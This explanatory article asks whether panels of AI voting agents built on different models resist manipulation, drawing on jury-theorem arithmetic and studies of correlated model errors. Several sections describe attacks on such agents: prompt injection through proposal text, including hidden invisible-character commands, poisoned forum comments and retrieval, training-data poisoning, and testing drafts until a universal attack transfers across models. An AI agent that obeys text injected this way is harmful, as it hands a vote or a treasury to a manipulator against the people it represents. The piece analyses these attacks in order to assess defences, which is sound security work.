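# Can one manipulator sway a vote of AI agents built on different models with different priorities?

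## What are AI voting agents, and what would it mean to capture their vote?

An AI voting agent is a language-model system that casts a vote, or recommends one that people usually follow, under instructions from a person or organisation. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to write a fitting reply. An agent's base model is the trained model it runs on, before anyone adds instructions or tools such as web search. A model family is a group of models from one developer that share design, data or ancestry. Instructions, and sometimes further training, give the agent its priorities, the values or goals it weighs when it votes. A panel is a group of agents whose votes go into one decision, and its decision rule sets how many votes must agree, such as a majority, five of seven, or all.

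*Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents on blockchains, classifies agents by how much they do alone, as assistive, semi-automatic or automatic. The difference matters little to a manipulator when a person approves every recommendation without reading the proposal. The survey also found isolated studies of AI in blockchain governance but no unified account of its security.

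### Blockchain organisations

A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. Members hold tokens and usually vote in proportion to their holdings. Smart contracts, which are programs stored on the ledger, then carry out the result, which may mean paying money out of a treasury. Turnout often falls well below 10%, and Fortune (2026) reported that a small group of large holders, or "whales", often decides the result. An AI agent that reads every proposal looks like an obvious remedy.

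In *DAO-AI*, Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025) built an AI voting agent and ran it on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs, including the lending service Aave and the exchange Uniswap. The agent used one base model, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, and never cast a live vote. Given a link to a proposal, the system fetched the text and voting record, gauged the sentiment of the forum discussion, tracked how the tally had changed and looked up market data. It then put all of this into one prompt, with an instruction to pick the option that would maximise the organisation's long-term growth.

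The agent's choice matched the real outcome 92.5% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the average human voter. Matching the outcome was usually easy, because the winning option took 99% of the voting power on the median proposal. On the 156 proposals where the winner had 60% or less, the agent matched the outcome only 54.2% of the time. Close votes are also where a manipulator needs to change the fewest votes, so the 92.5% figure is little evidence of security.

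The NEAR Foundation, which supports the NEAR blockchain, planned to build agents that would cast real votes. NEAR Foundation's *AI Governance Product Roadmap* describes three products: a dashboard on which AI evaluates proposals (due in late 2025), a delegate that votes based on those evaluations (early 2026) and a manager that adds and removes group members (mid-2026). The Foundation meant to build a single delegate and let users copy it and change the copy's criteria, for example so that it voted based only on expert opinion. The team released an early version of the dashboard. One forum user praised it but said it was too early to trust an agent with much voting power and suggested a limit.

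NEAR's later governance plans do not mention the delegate. House of Stake, the body through which NEAR's token holders vote, narrowed its mandate to economic policy in spring 2026. It also paused its Endorsed Delegates, a formal role for human representatives, because only 56 of the 425 addresses that had locked tokens for voting had delegated to one. NEAR Foundation's *Governance Public Roadmap* runs to the end of 2026 and lists no AI delegate. This omission is weak evidence that the work stopped, because the Foundation's AI team kept its roadmap separate from House of Stake's. House of Stake was still running in November 2026, when its voters backed, with 99.96% support, a cut in the maximum rate at which the network issues new tokens, according to EconoTimes' *NEAR House of Stake Voters Back Proposed Issuance Cut to 1.6%*.

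### Shareholder meetings

Big investors own shares in thousands of companies and can vote at their annual meetings. Many buy voting recommendations from proxy advisers, and two firms, ISS and Glass Lewis, dominate that market. The advice is not binding, but American Banker's *JPMorgan drops proxy advisory firms in favor of AI platform* notes that most research finds institutional investors often follow it. A system that only makes recommendations can therefore decide many votes.

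In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management arm dropped outside advisers for its votes at US companies and announced an in-house AI system, Proxy IQ. Reports differ on how much the system decides. Torrenzano (2026), in *Jamie Dimon’s bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow*, wrote that JPMorgan would rely solely on it. ESG Today's *JPMorgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with New Internal AI Platform* says it covers every part of the US voting process. Banking Dive describes it more modestly, as a tool "to help make voting decisions". Torrenzano puts the firm's client assets at more than $7 trillion, while ESG Today gives over $4.5 trillion under management.

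The modest version is probably closer to the truth. Particle.news' *JPMorgan Replaces Proxy Advisers With In-House AI for U.S. Shareholder Votes* reports that Proxy IQ analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings for portfolio managers, and that JPMorgan plans full US use from 1 April 2026. If managers nearly always accept the analysis, Proxy IQ is effectively a voting agent. If they often overrule it, a manipulator still has to persuade people. The political scientist Andrew Hall noted in Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate* that JPMorgan gave few details of how the system would work.

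### Contracts that a panel settles

GenLayer is a blockchain network designed around a panel from the start. Every blockchain has validators, the computers that check transactions. On most networks, validators run the same calculation and must get the same answer. GenLayer connects each validator to a language model so that the network can settle contracts whose terms require judgement. Its validators may therefore disagree even when all of them are honest.

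GenLayer uses flood insurance to explain the procedure. A policyholder requests a payout for a flooded house. The contract collects data from the web, and a randomly selected lead validator checks a reputable source, such as the BBC's website, and proposes a decision. The other validators compare the proposal with their own models' results, then vote. If a majority agrees, the contract pays. Anyone with an interest in the result can appeal within a set period, which brings in more validators and may overturn the decision.

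### What counts as capture

A manipulator is one person or group trying to change the outcome of a vote by influencing the agents, without owning a majority of the votes. The manipulator captures the vote by getting an outcome that the panel would not have chosen otherwise. Changing two of seven votes is not capture if the result stays the same. But if three of the seven agents already favoured the proposal on its merits, winning over one more is enough under majority rule.

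Agents can make bad decisions without being captured. They misread proposals, and the same model can answer the same question differently on two occasions. DAO-AI's agent differed from the recorded outcome in almost half of the contested votes with nobody interfering, though it may sometimes have been right. Errors made without manipulation matter here mainly because they show whether models fail on the same questions, and because a panel already close to the wrong answer is easier to manipulate.

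Vote buying is also a different problem, because a buyer pays token holders or acquires their tokens without influencing the agents' judgement. Creating fake voters, known as a Sybil attack, is another separate problem, in which one person poses as many to collect many ballots. Using a wider range of models doesn't protect against either. Weighting votes by tokens already limits Sybil attacks, because splitting a holding among a hundred addresses adds no voting power.

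Ordinary persuasion is harder to distinguish from manipulation. Winning votes by adding a true and relevant fact is not manipulation, while using a hidden command or an invented endorsement is manipulation by any definition. Wording tuned by trial and error on the models that will read it falls somewhere between the two. Hall imagines a market in which three AI systems control 80% of proxy votes. A company that wants to defeat a shareholder proposal would study those three models instead of lobbying millions of shareholders. Hall grants that proposers already choose their framing carefully, but suspects that AI is susceptible to kinds of framing that would not work on people. If so, a text can capture a vote without containing commands or outright lies.

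### Where a manipulator can get in

The easiest way to manipulate the agents is through the proposal text, because the proposer writes it and every agent has to read it. The proposer can slant the argument, and can also plant a prompt injection, which is text in the reading material that an agent obeys as if it were an instruction. Hall changed his own AI delegate's recommendation this way, using characters invisible to human readers.

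Most agents also fetch documents or search results before deciding, a step called retrieval. This lets people influence an agent even if they have no control over the proposal. DAO-AI's agent, for example, reads forum comments, the running tally and market data. A small group could post dozens of friendly comments, or vote early to make a lead look settled. Fake identities become somewhat useful again, because a forum account needs no tokens.

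Capponi and colleagues have some evidence on how much such material influences their agent. They compared its choice at the start of each vote, when it had only the proposal, the proposer's reputation and similar past cases, with its choice at the end, when it also had the discussion and the tallies. The choice changed on 134 proposals, about 4% of the total. That small share reflects the effect of ordinary discussion, in which nobody was writing comments to mislead the agent.

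The agents on some panels share a preparatory step, such as a common prompt or a summary that one system writes for all of them. Copies of NEAR's planned delegate, for example, would have based their votes on evaluations from the same dashboard. A manipulator who skewed one of those evaluations would have affected every copy that relied on it, whatever criteria its owner had chosen. Sharing this step saves work and makes the votes easier to audit, but it also lets an attacker influence many agents through a single target.

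A manipulator can also influence votes through the messages agents send each other. In GenLayer, a lead validator proposes an answer and the others judge it. The others also consult their own models, so a corrupted leader cannot simply dictate the answer, but its proposal still shapes the question they consider. In panels that debate before voting, one manipulated agent can keep arguing with the others.

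The slowest way to influence an agent is through its training data. Developers gather text from the open web, and operators may train their agents further on past votes or on a user's own writing. A manipulator who plants material in that data could bias an agent months before a proposal exists, but would have to guess which later vote it will affect.

### The claim that diversity protects

The best-known warning against giving such decisions to a single AI comes from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. In September 2025 Buterin commented on an experiment by Eito Miyamura, which suggested that hidden commands in a calendar invitation could trick ChatGPT into revealing private data. If an organisation used one AI to hand out funds, Buterin wrote, people would put a jailbreak (a text that gets a model to drop its rules) and a demand for all the money wherever they could.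 Buterin preferred an open market to which outsiders bring their own models. Richardson (2025), in *Vitalik Buterin Warns Against ‘Naive AI Governance,’ Pushes for This Market-Driven Alternative*, quotes one reason: such a market "gives you model diversity in real time". Buterin also argued that both the people who submit models and outside speculators would have an incentive to watch for faults and correct them.

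GenLayer makes the bolder claim that, although prompt injection might compromise a single model, such attacks are "exponentially harder to pull off against a diverse set of unknown models". The word "exponentially" would be justified if attacks succeeded or failed independently on each model. For example, a planted text that fools any given model 30% of the time would then fool two models together 9% of the time and three together 2.7% of the time, and each further model would lower the figure again. But if a text that fools one model tends to fool the others, the figure falls far more slowly, and in the worst case it stays at 30%.

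GenLayer makes a similar argument about random mistakes, where it is more convincing because several models are unlikely to all get the same question wrong by chance. A manipulator, however, can rewrite a text until it works and then show that version to every agent. GenLayer's claim includes the word "unknown" because an attacker who cannot tell which models will vote cannot test the text on exactly those models. This protection depends on how many models are in common use, since an attacker can test the text on all of them if there are only a few.

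"Diversity" can also mean several things, and a panel may have one kind without the others. The simplest kind is diversity in base models. *Launch Risk Posture*, a small demonstration from MIT Media Lab, used models from three developers: GPT 5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.5. The panel had to advise a fictional online cooperative on releasing a file-sharing feature, with five options to choose from. Grok timed out. The other two answered eight times each and chose a tightly limited pilot all 16 times. No humans voted, so the models' choice stood. The two models that answered never disagreed, despite coming from different developers. But one fictional case without an attacker proves little, and a cautious pilot may just have been the sensible answer.

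NEAR's copied delegates would have offered diversity in priorities. In February 2026, Buterin proposed a more personal version, in which each voter has an agent that learns from their writing, conversations and stated preferences, votes on their behalf, and stops to ask them when it is unsure. A million people could have a million agents with different priorities, but all of those agents could run on the same base model. A prompt injection that makes this model ignore its instructions would also make it ignore those priorities.

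Agents can also differ in their sources of information. In GenLayer's flood example, the validators may use different models but still depend on one news page. If that page is false, better models may well repeat its contents more faithfully. Changing the models or their priorities does not fix this, so some of the agents would have to check other sources.

Researchers who test these protections commonly measure the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its goal. An attack transfers if it works on one model and then also works on another. A universal attack is a text that works on many models with little or no change. Correlated errors are mistakes that different models make on the same items more often than chance would produce, with or without an attacker. They reduce a panel's effective number of votes, which is the number of independent voters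 that would provide as much information as the panel. For example, nine agents that always make the same mistakes have one effective vote.

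## When does adding different voters stop a manipulator, in theory?

Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, is the classic mathematical case for large groups. It concerns a group that chooses by majority between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that errors are independent, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. Under those assumptions, a larger group (with an odd number of members, to avoid ties) is more likely to decide correctly, and its chance of doing so approaches certainty as it grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to repeated tosses of one coin biased towards the truth.

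A tiny bias toward the right answer can be enough. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, calculate that if 100,000 voters are each right 51% of the time, their majority is right with a probability of about 0.99999999987. They take this as a sign that something is wrong with the premises, since no real electorate is that reliable, and they mainly blame the assumption that voters are independent.

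### The theorem as a model of an attack

The same arithmetic describes a manipulator. Suppose that all k agents on a panel would reject a proposal if left alone, and that the manipulator's text fools each of them, independently, with probability p. To fool an agent here means to win its vote. If k is odd, the manipulator needs m = (k + 1)/2 votes, and the chance of getting at least that many is

P(capture) = sum, for j from m to k, of C(k, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(k − j)

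where C(k, j) is the number of ways to pick j agents out of k. Each term in the sum is the chance that the text fools exactly j agents.

If a text has a 30% chance of fooling each of seven agents independently (p = 0.3), it fools exactly four of them 9.7% of the time, exactly five 2.5% of the time, and six or seven about 0.4% of the time. The manipulator therefore fools a majority 12.6% of the time, well below the 30% chance against one agent. With 21 agents, the chance would be 2.6%. GenLayer's "exponentially harder" claim depends on this independence, although the chance falls more slowly than it would if the text had to fool every agent.

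Now suppose the attack fools each agent with probability p = 0.6. The manipulator's chance of winning the vote is 71% with seven agents and 83% with 21, so a panel is easier to capture than a single agent and becomes easier still as it grows. By Condorcet's reasoning, adding independent voters helps only when p is below one half, and makes no difference when p is exactly one half. An operator who doesn't know whether an attack fools a typical agent 40% or 60% of the time can't tell whether adding agents is a defence.

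We can judge whether a manipulator has captured a panel by comparing the panel's vote with how it would have voted without the manipulation. This comparison works even if the question has no correct answer, so it avoids one objection to Condorcet jury theorems. Those theorems assume a correct answer, and critics doubt that votes about values or priorities have one.

### Attacks that work on everyone

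The weak premise is independence, and agents can fail to be independent even if they never talk to each other. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government in late 2007 that asks a group of economists whether a recession is coming and prevents any contact between them. If the economists all read the same misleading bank balance sheets, or share a wrong theory about credit markets, they will tend to be wrong together. Similarly, agents on a panel all read the manipulator's text, and their training may have left them with the same weaknesses.

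Suppose each agent still has a 30% chance of being fooled, but 20% of attacks are universal and fool every agent. The other 80% fool each agent independently with probability 0.125. Testing agents one at a time would not reveal the difference, because the average is still 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. But an attack now sways a majority vote of seven agents 20.5% of the time instead of 12.6%. Nearly all of that 20.5% comes from the universal attacks, and adding more agents can never bring the rate below 20%.

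| Agents on the panel | Independent, p = 0.3 | Independent, p = 0.6 | p = 0.3, with 20% universal attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 60.0% | 30.0% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 64.8% | 23.4% |
| 7 | 12.6% | 71.0% | 20.5% |
| 21 | 2.6% | 82.6% | 20.0% |

Under universal attacks, the first few agents remove almost all the risk that adding agents can remove. After that, the operator can reduce the risk further only by changing which models are on the panel, so that fewer texts work on all of them. A panel of seven is still vulnerable if only one or two agents lack the common weakness, because the other five or six are a majority.

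*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) uses the same structure for ordinary errors. In this model, some questions are so hard that all models fail together, and on the rest they fail independently. If s is the share of these hard questions and each model fails on the remaining questions with probability a, all k models fail together at a rate of s + (1 − s) × a^k. Adding models quickly shrinks the second term, so the rate falls toward s but never below it.

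Even a partial shared weakness can have this effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that, in the limit, a group is only "as good as the facts" that all its members face. If the circumstances make each member more likely to be wrong than right, the majority in a very large group will be wrong. Suppose that 20% of texts fool each agent with probability 0.6, and the rest do so with probability 0.225, which again averages 30%. The manipulator then fools a majority of seven agents 18.2% of the time and a majority of 21 agents 16.7% of the time. But with 101 agents the rate rises to about 19.6%, and it approaches 20% as more are added. Past a certain size, extra agents mainly help the manipulator, because they make the texts that fool each agent with probability 0.6 more likely to fool a majority.

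The floor also does not depend on sorting attacks into two kinds. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, give each agent a score with a shared part and a private part, both following a bell curve. A large panel averages out only the private part. In their formula, if each agent is wrong 30% of the time and the scores have a correlation of 0.5, a majority vote is still wrong about 23% of the time even with an unlimited number of agents.

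### When the weak agents fall first

In the theoretical models so far, all agents are equally easy to fool. A panel built on several AI models will usually include some that are much weaker than others, and their weaknesses may be nested, meaning any text that fools a strong model also fools every weaker one.

A panel might have five agents that a manipulative text fools 1%, 2%, 10%, 45% and 50% of the time. If their weaknesses are nested, meaning that any text that fools one agent also fools every weaker one, a majority is fooled whenever the agent with the 10% rate is, so 10% of the time. The two strongest agents don't lower that rate, because the other three already form a majority. If the agents' failures were independent, a majority would be fooled about 3% of the time. The strongest agent alone would be fooled 1% of the time, so it would do better than the panel in either case.

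Dropping the two weakest agents greatly reduces the risk. The manipulator wins the vote of the remaining three 2% of the time if their weaknesses are nested, and about 0.3% of the time if they are independent. Adding back the two weakest, which are fooled 45% and 50% of the time, therefore multiplies the risk by five if weaknesses are nested and by about ten if they are independent, even though neither model is fooled more than half the time. The theorem that larger groups do better assumes equally reliable voters, and a larger group can do worse when its new members are much less reliable.

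Diversity among models can mean differences in how they reason or in how good they are. Only differences in reasoning, which may reduce shared errors, help a vote. An operator who adds three cheap models from three new developers may get mostly differences in quality.

### Close votes and repeated drafts

So far the manipulator has started from a panel that is unanimously against the proposal. Real panels disagree, and on a seven-agent panel that leans 4 to 3 against, one flipped vote is enough. If the text flips each of the four opponents independently with probability 0.3, at least one of them switches 76% of the time. A panel that leans 5 to 2 falls 47% of the time, compared with 12.6% for one that starts unanimous. (This assumes that the text doesn't put off any agent that already agreed.)

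In a close vote, shared weaknesses instead help the panel resist. With the same 30% average, if 20% of attacks fool every agent, the manipulator flips the 4-to-3 panel 53% of the time instead of 76%. The manipulator needs to change only one vote, and is more likely to find one agent to fool when the four have separate weaknesses than when they tend to resist the same attacks. So if agents are equally easy to fool, making them more independent makes a lopsided vote safer but a close vote easier to manipulate.

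A manipulator can also test many drafts of a text before submitting one. If each draft has an independent 5% chance of capturing the panel, the chance that at least one of 50 drafts succeeds is about 92% (1 − 0.95^50). To hold that overall chance to 5%, the panel would have to stop all but about one draft in a thousand.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that drafts succeed independently. Suppose one panel in ten is swayed by half of all drafts, and the other nine by none. The average success rate is still 5% per draft, but an attacker with 50 drafts now succeeds only about 10% of the time, because most panels resist every draft. On the other hand, an attacker who learns from each failure may do better than independent tries would suggest.

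GenLayer's unknown models are meant to prevent such testing. If agents fail independently, an attacker learns nothing about the panel by practising on other models. If some attacks are universal, the attacker can learn a lot this way, provided the test models share the panel's weakness. In the probability model above, a text that fools one test model has a two-thirds chance of being universal, and a text that fools three has a 99% chance. The attacker doesn't need to know which models will vote, and a set of ten drafts will include at least one universal text 89% of the time. Secrecy therefore protects a panel less the more often attacks transfer between real models.

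### How many votes a panel really has

Researchers often summarise shared errors in one number, the effective number of votes. The usual formula comes from the statistician Leslie Kish, who worked on surveys:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of agents and r is the average correlation between the errors of two agents. A correlation of 0 means one agent's error gives no information about the other's, and 1 means they always err together.

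The formula follows from how much the share of correct votes varies from case to case. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of that share for k equally reliable voters, each correct with probability p, as p(1 − p)/k × (1 + (k − 1)r). For n independent voters, it is p(1 − p)/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives Kish's result. The paper also points out that if r stays above zero, the first variance doesn't shrink to zero as voters are added.

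With r = 0.25, seven agents are equivalent to 2.8 independent agents, and 100 are equivalent to 3.9. However many agents are added, the figure stays below 1/r, which is four. In the universal-attack model, r is 0.58, so seven agents are equivalent to 1.6 independent agents. Kohli (2026) applies the formula to AI judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Because the formula assumes roughly equal correlations between all pairs, Kohli checks it against a second estimate that doesn't.

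Correlation also slows the rate at which a guarantee improves as the panel grows. *RoPoLL* (2026), which studies panels of AI judges that score answers, bounds the chance that its protection against bad judges fails. The bound shrinks exponentially with panel size if the judges are independent, but only in proportion to 1/n_eff if they are correlated, and n_eff (the effective number of independent judges) levels off as the panel grows. Correlation therefore removes the exponential gain that GenLayer's argument depends on.

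Jury theorists reached similar conclusions long before language models. Krishna Ladha's 1992 paper on free speech and correlated votes gives conditions under which Condorcet's conclusions still hold. Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet’s Jury Theorem*, summarises these conditions as an upper limit on the average correlation between votes, which is lower for larger juries. Ladha also showed that shared information makes votes correlate even among jurors who don't influence each other.

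### What pairwise correlation leaves out

The effective number of votes is a useful warning, but it can't be converted into a capture rate because it reflects only how pairs of agents fail together. A majority of three or more also depends on how larger groups fail together.

One of Kaniovski's examples shows that a manipulator's chance of winning a majority can differ between panels with the same pairwise correlation. Suppose there are three agents and four equally common kinds of text. On the first panel, one kind fools all three agents, and each of the other three kinds fools a different agent. On the second panel, one kind fools nobody, and each of the other three fools a different pair. On both panels, each agent is fooled half the time and any two are fooled together a quarter of the time, as they would be if they were independent. The pairwise correlation is therefore zero, and Kish's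 formula counts both panels as three full votes. Yet the manipulator wins a majority 25% of the time on the first panel and 75% of the time on the second. All three agents are fooled together 25% of the time on the first panel and never on the second.

Kaniovski also considers a more ordinary jury of three, in which each member is right 75% of the time and the correlation between votes is 0.2. The majority could be right anywhere from 70% to 90% of the time. At 70%, the jury does worse than a single member, even though all three members are never wrong together. At 90%, the majority is wrong only when all three members are. *Bounds on the competence of a homogeneous jury* (2012) shows that large juries of modest ability could also do worse than a coin toss, and that this can't be ruled out without knowing how their votes correlate.

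Chen proves that for three or more models, individual failure rates and pairwise correlations never determine how often all the models fail together, because there are too many unknowns. Seven agents can be fooled or not in 128 combinations, but the seven individual rates, the 21 pairwise correlations and the rule that all probabilities add up to one supply only 29 equations. Chen recommends measuring the rate of joint failure directly. Estimating it from correlations is especially risky for large panels, because a standard bell-curve model predicts that the rate falls to zero as models are added, but with shared failures it levels off above zero.

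This also explains why theorems about correlated juries seem to contradict each other. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a paper on AI trading signals, assumes one pattern of joint errors for three voters who are each right more than half the time. As correlation rises in that pattern, the majority's accuracy falls steadily from Condorcet's value for independent voters to that of a single voter. Kaniovski finds another pattern in which correlation does not change the majority's accuracy. Both results are correct, and they differ only in the pattern of joint errors.

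A low correlation in normal use can also hide a weakness that only an attacker would exploit. An older model of dependent juries has an "opinion leader", a person or source that each voter copies with some fixed probability and otherwise ignores. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) shows that if the leader is as reliable as the voters, the correlation between two votes is the square of that probability. Agents that copy a shared source 30% of the time therefore have a correlation of only 0.09. By Kish's formula, seven of them count as about 4.5 independent votes, so the group looks safe.

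Now suppose these agents are right 70% of the time on their own, and a manipulator takes over the source and makes it always wrong. An agent votes correctly only when it ignores the source, which it does 70% of the time, and also judges well, so it is right 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time. That is below one half, so a large panel will almost certainly lose. By Karge's theorem, a large enough panel of such agents decides correctly even when a manipulator controls the source, provided each agent copies the source less than about 29% of the time. The correlation at that limit is about 0.08, low enough that an operator could easily dismiss it.

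### Majority, supermajority or unanimity

An operator can also change the decision rule. Requiring more votes for approval makes bad proposals harder to push through but good ones easier to block. If approval takes five votes out of seven, a manipulator needs three agents to block a proposal, or one if approval must be unanimous.

The table gives the manipulator's chances of success against seven agents under each voting rule. It assumes that the agents would all vote correctly if left alone, and that a text fools each of them 30% of the time, whether the manipulator wants to pass or block a proposal.

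| Votes needed to approve | Pass a bad proposal: independent | Pass a bad proposal: 20% universal | Block a good proposal: independent | Block a good proposal: 20% universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 12.6% | 20.5% | 12.6% | 20.5% |
| 5 of 7 | 2.9% | 20.0% | 35.3% | 23.7% |
| 6 of 7 | 0.4% | 20.0% | 67.1% | 37.2% |
| 7 of 7 | 0.02% | 20.0% | 91.8% | 68.6% |

If agents fail independently, a supermajority rule protects well against bad approvals. Requiring five of seven votes cuts the risk by more than three quarters. If some attacks are universal, moving from a majority to unanimity lowers that risk by half a percentage point and more than triples the blocker's chances. Nested weaknesses fall between these cases. For the five agents with rates from 1% to 50%, the manipulator succeeds 10% of the time under majority rule, 2% under a four-fifths rule and 1% under unanimity, because the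 stricter rules require fooling the stronger agents too.

Strict rules also block good proposals when agents make honest mistakes. If each of seven agents wrongly rejects a good proposal 5% of the time, independently, a unanimity rule blocks about 30% of good proposals even without an attacker. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens when a proposal fails. A treasury can usually vote again on a grant it failed to approve, but it often can't recover funds sent to a thief. However, a manipulator who blocks an urgent security fix can do serious damage.

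*The Consensus Trap* (2026) considers voting rules that use only the agents' final answers and treat all agents alike and all options alike. If such a rule reliably picks the answer of an honest majority, it must also pick the answer of a corrupted one, because the two cases are identical except that the answers are swapped. A supermajority rule avoids this by favouring rejection, but that gives an advantage to a manipulator who wants to block a proposal. The other ways to avoid it are to trust some agents more than others or to use more information than their final votes.

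Li and Hai set the approval threshold by comparing the harm from accepting bad proposals with the harm from rejecting good ones, each multiplied by how common such proposals are. The larger the first is relative to the second, the more votes approval should require. They tested this rule on 174,384 votes by 28 language models in four tasks with known answers, such as checking facts and reviewing code. When it assumed that the models erred independently, the rule reduced losses by about 13% compared with a simple majority. Accounting for shared errors brought the reduction to about 16% and changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases. Nobody was attacking these models, so the results don't measure how well the rule resists a manipulator, who could shift the error rates it relies on.

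Li and Hai also found that unanimous approval can be weaker evidence that a proposal is good than a split vote, if agents' errors are more closely linked on bad proposals than on good ones, as they are under universal attacks. Suppose that each of seven agents independently approves a good proposal 80% of the time, and that a manipulated proposal succeeds as in the universal-attack model. A good proposal wins all seven votes 21% of the time and a manipulated one 20% of the time, so a 7-to-0 result is almost no help in telling them apart. A 6-to-1 result is about 20,000 times as likely for the good proposal, because manipulated proposals that win six votes nearly always win the seventh.

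## Do models from different developers make independent mistakes?

Engineers asked a similar question about ordinary software decades ago. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, all versions run together, and a voting step selects the majority output. The protection depends on the versions failing on different inputs, as it does with a mixed panel of AI agents.

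*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities worked from one specification without communicating, and each version went through a million automated tests, according to the embedded-software writer Jack Ganssle. Individually, the versions were extremely reliable. But *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reported that two or more failed on the same input much more often than independence would predict. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes this to programmers reading ambiguous specifications the same way and choosing similar designs.

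Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misdescribing it. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites Hatton's later finding that voting among versions can still improve reliability when their failures aren't independent. For AI panels, then, it matters how much the models' errors overlap and how much voting still helps.

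### Picking the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on two public leaderboards. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong options, so if errors were random, two models that both got a question wrong would choose the same wrong answer a third of the time. They did so 60% of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random errors.

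Models from the same developer made matching errors more often, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. On Helm, a model one standard deviation more accurate than average also matched other models' errors about 5 points more often, even after the researchers controlled for shared developers. An operator who picks the best model from each leading developer may therefore get more shared errors than expected. Some of these may come from faulty answer keys, since good models will all be marked wrong for the same answer when the official answer is wrong.

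Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, then simulated a job market. Each firm ranked the applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably weak, so the models may have been right to rank them low. But an applicant whom one model underrated could not rely on the others to rank them higher.

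In a yes-or-no vote, two agents that are both wrong always cast the same vote, so the risk depends on how often they are wrong about the same proposals. The 60% figure therefore doesn't apply directly to such a vote.

### Nine judges with about two votes

Kohli tested whether different models make independent mistakes, using nine AI judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Each judge read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. 100 people had also answered each of the 1,000 questions, and the most common human answer counted as correct. The judges were wrong on 28% to 36% of the questions.

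The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. The nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes by Kish's formula and 2.16 by Kohli's cross-check. The first five judges supplied 90% of that total. All nine were wrong on the same 51 questions, where fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member, Qwen3-32B. Kohli simulated nine judges with the same individual error patterns but independent votes, and their majority was right about 94% of the time. When all nine judges on the real panel agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if their votes were independent.

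Three further tests gave similar results, with the panel scoring below its best member each time. On a second set of sentence pairs, the panel scored 77.7% and its best member 84.2%. On judging which of two explanations was more plausible, the scores were 88.7% and 91.2%, and on choosing the better of two chatbot replies, they were 92.7% and 95.5%. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy barely helped.

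People often disagreed about the sentence pairs, so a judge's "error" may be a reasonable minority view. Kohli checked the 179 questions on which at least 80% of people agreed. On those, the panel was equivalent to 2.67 independent votes, more than on the full set but still far fewer than nine. Differences in difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explained only 6.8% of the gap between 72% and 94%.

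Kohli estimates that human panels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the three tasks with human labels. This comparison is weaker than the rest of the study because Kohli simulated the panels, drawing ten labels per question at random from the pool of 100 and treating the people who gave them as interchangeable. The same pool also defined the correct answer, which favours the humans. The estimate suggests that people's errors overlap less than models' errors, but it can't show by how much.

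### How much a different developer helps

Models from different families also make overlapping mistakes. When Kohli kept only one model from each family, the panel went from being equivalent to 2.18 independent votes to 1.93, partly because it had shrunk to seven models and partly because the best model in each family tended to fail on the same hard questions. The three highest correlations all paired models from different families. Claude and Gemini had the highest, at 0.60, compared with 0.44 for the two OpenAI models.

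*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) found a larger gap. It used 21 judges to check facts about 12,726 products, such as whether a description supported the claim that a laptop stand was silver. The judges were seven models, each from a different family and each given three different prompts. Their errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. The 0.53 therefore describes one model answering under different instructions, which is closer to NEAR's plan for copied delegates than to a panel with two models from one developer. Together, the 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes.

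This panel did beat its best member, by 95.2% to 92.1%. Panels of only three judges scored 91.8% on average when they used three model families with one prompt each, and 89.9% when they used one family with three prompts. Part of the full panel's lead comes from how the team set the correct answers. For 89% of the products, the team accepted the existing label because the panel's majority agreed with it, so the majority was automatically scored as correct on those products. An expert who checked 400 of these labels overturned 12. Even so, a panel's effective number of votes isn't enough to tell whether it will beat its best member, since Kohli's judges had a similar average correlation and gained nothing over theirs.

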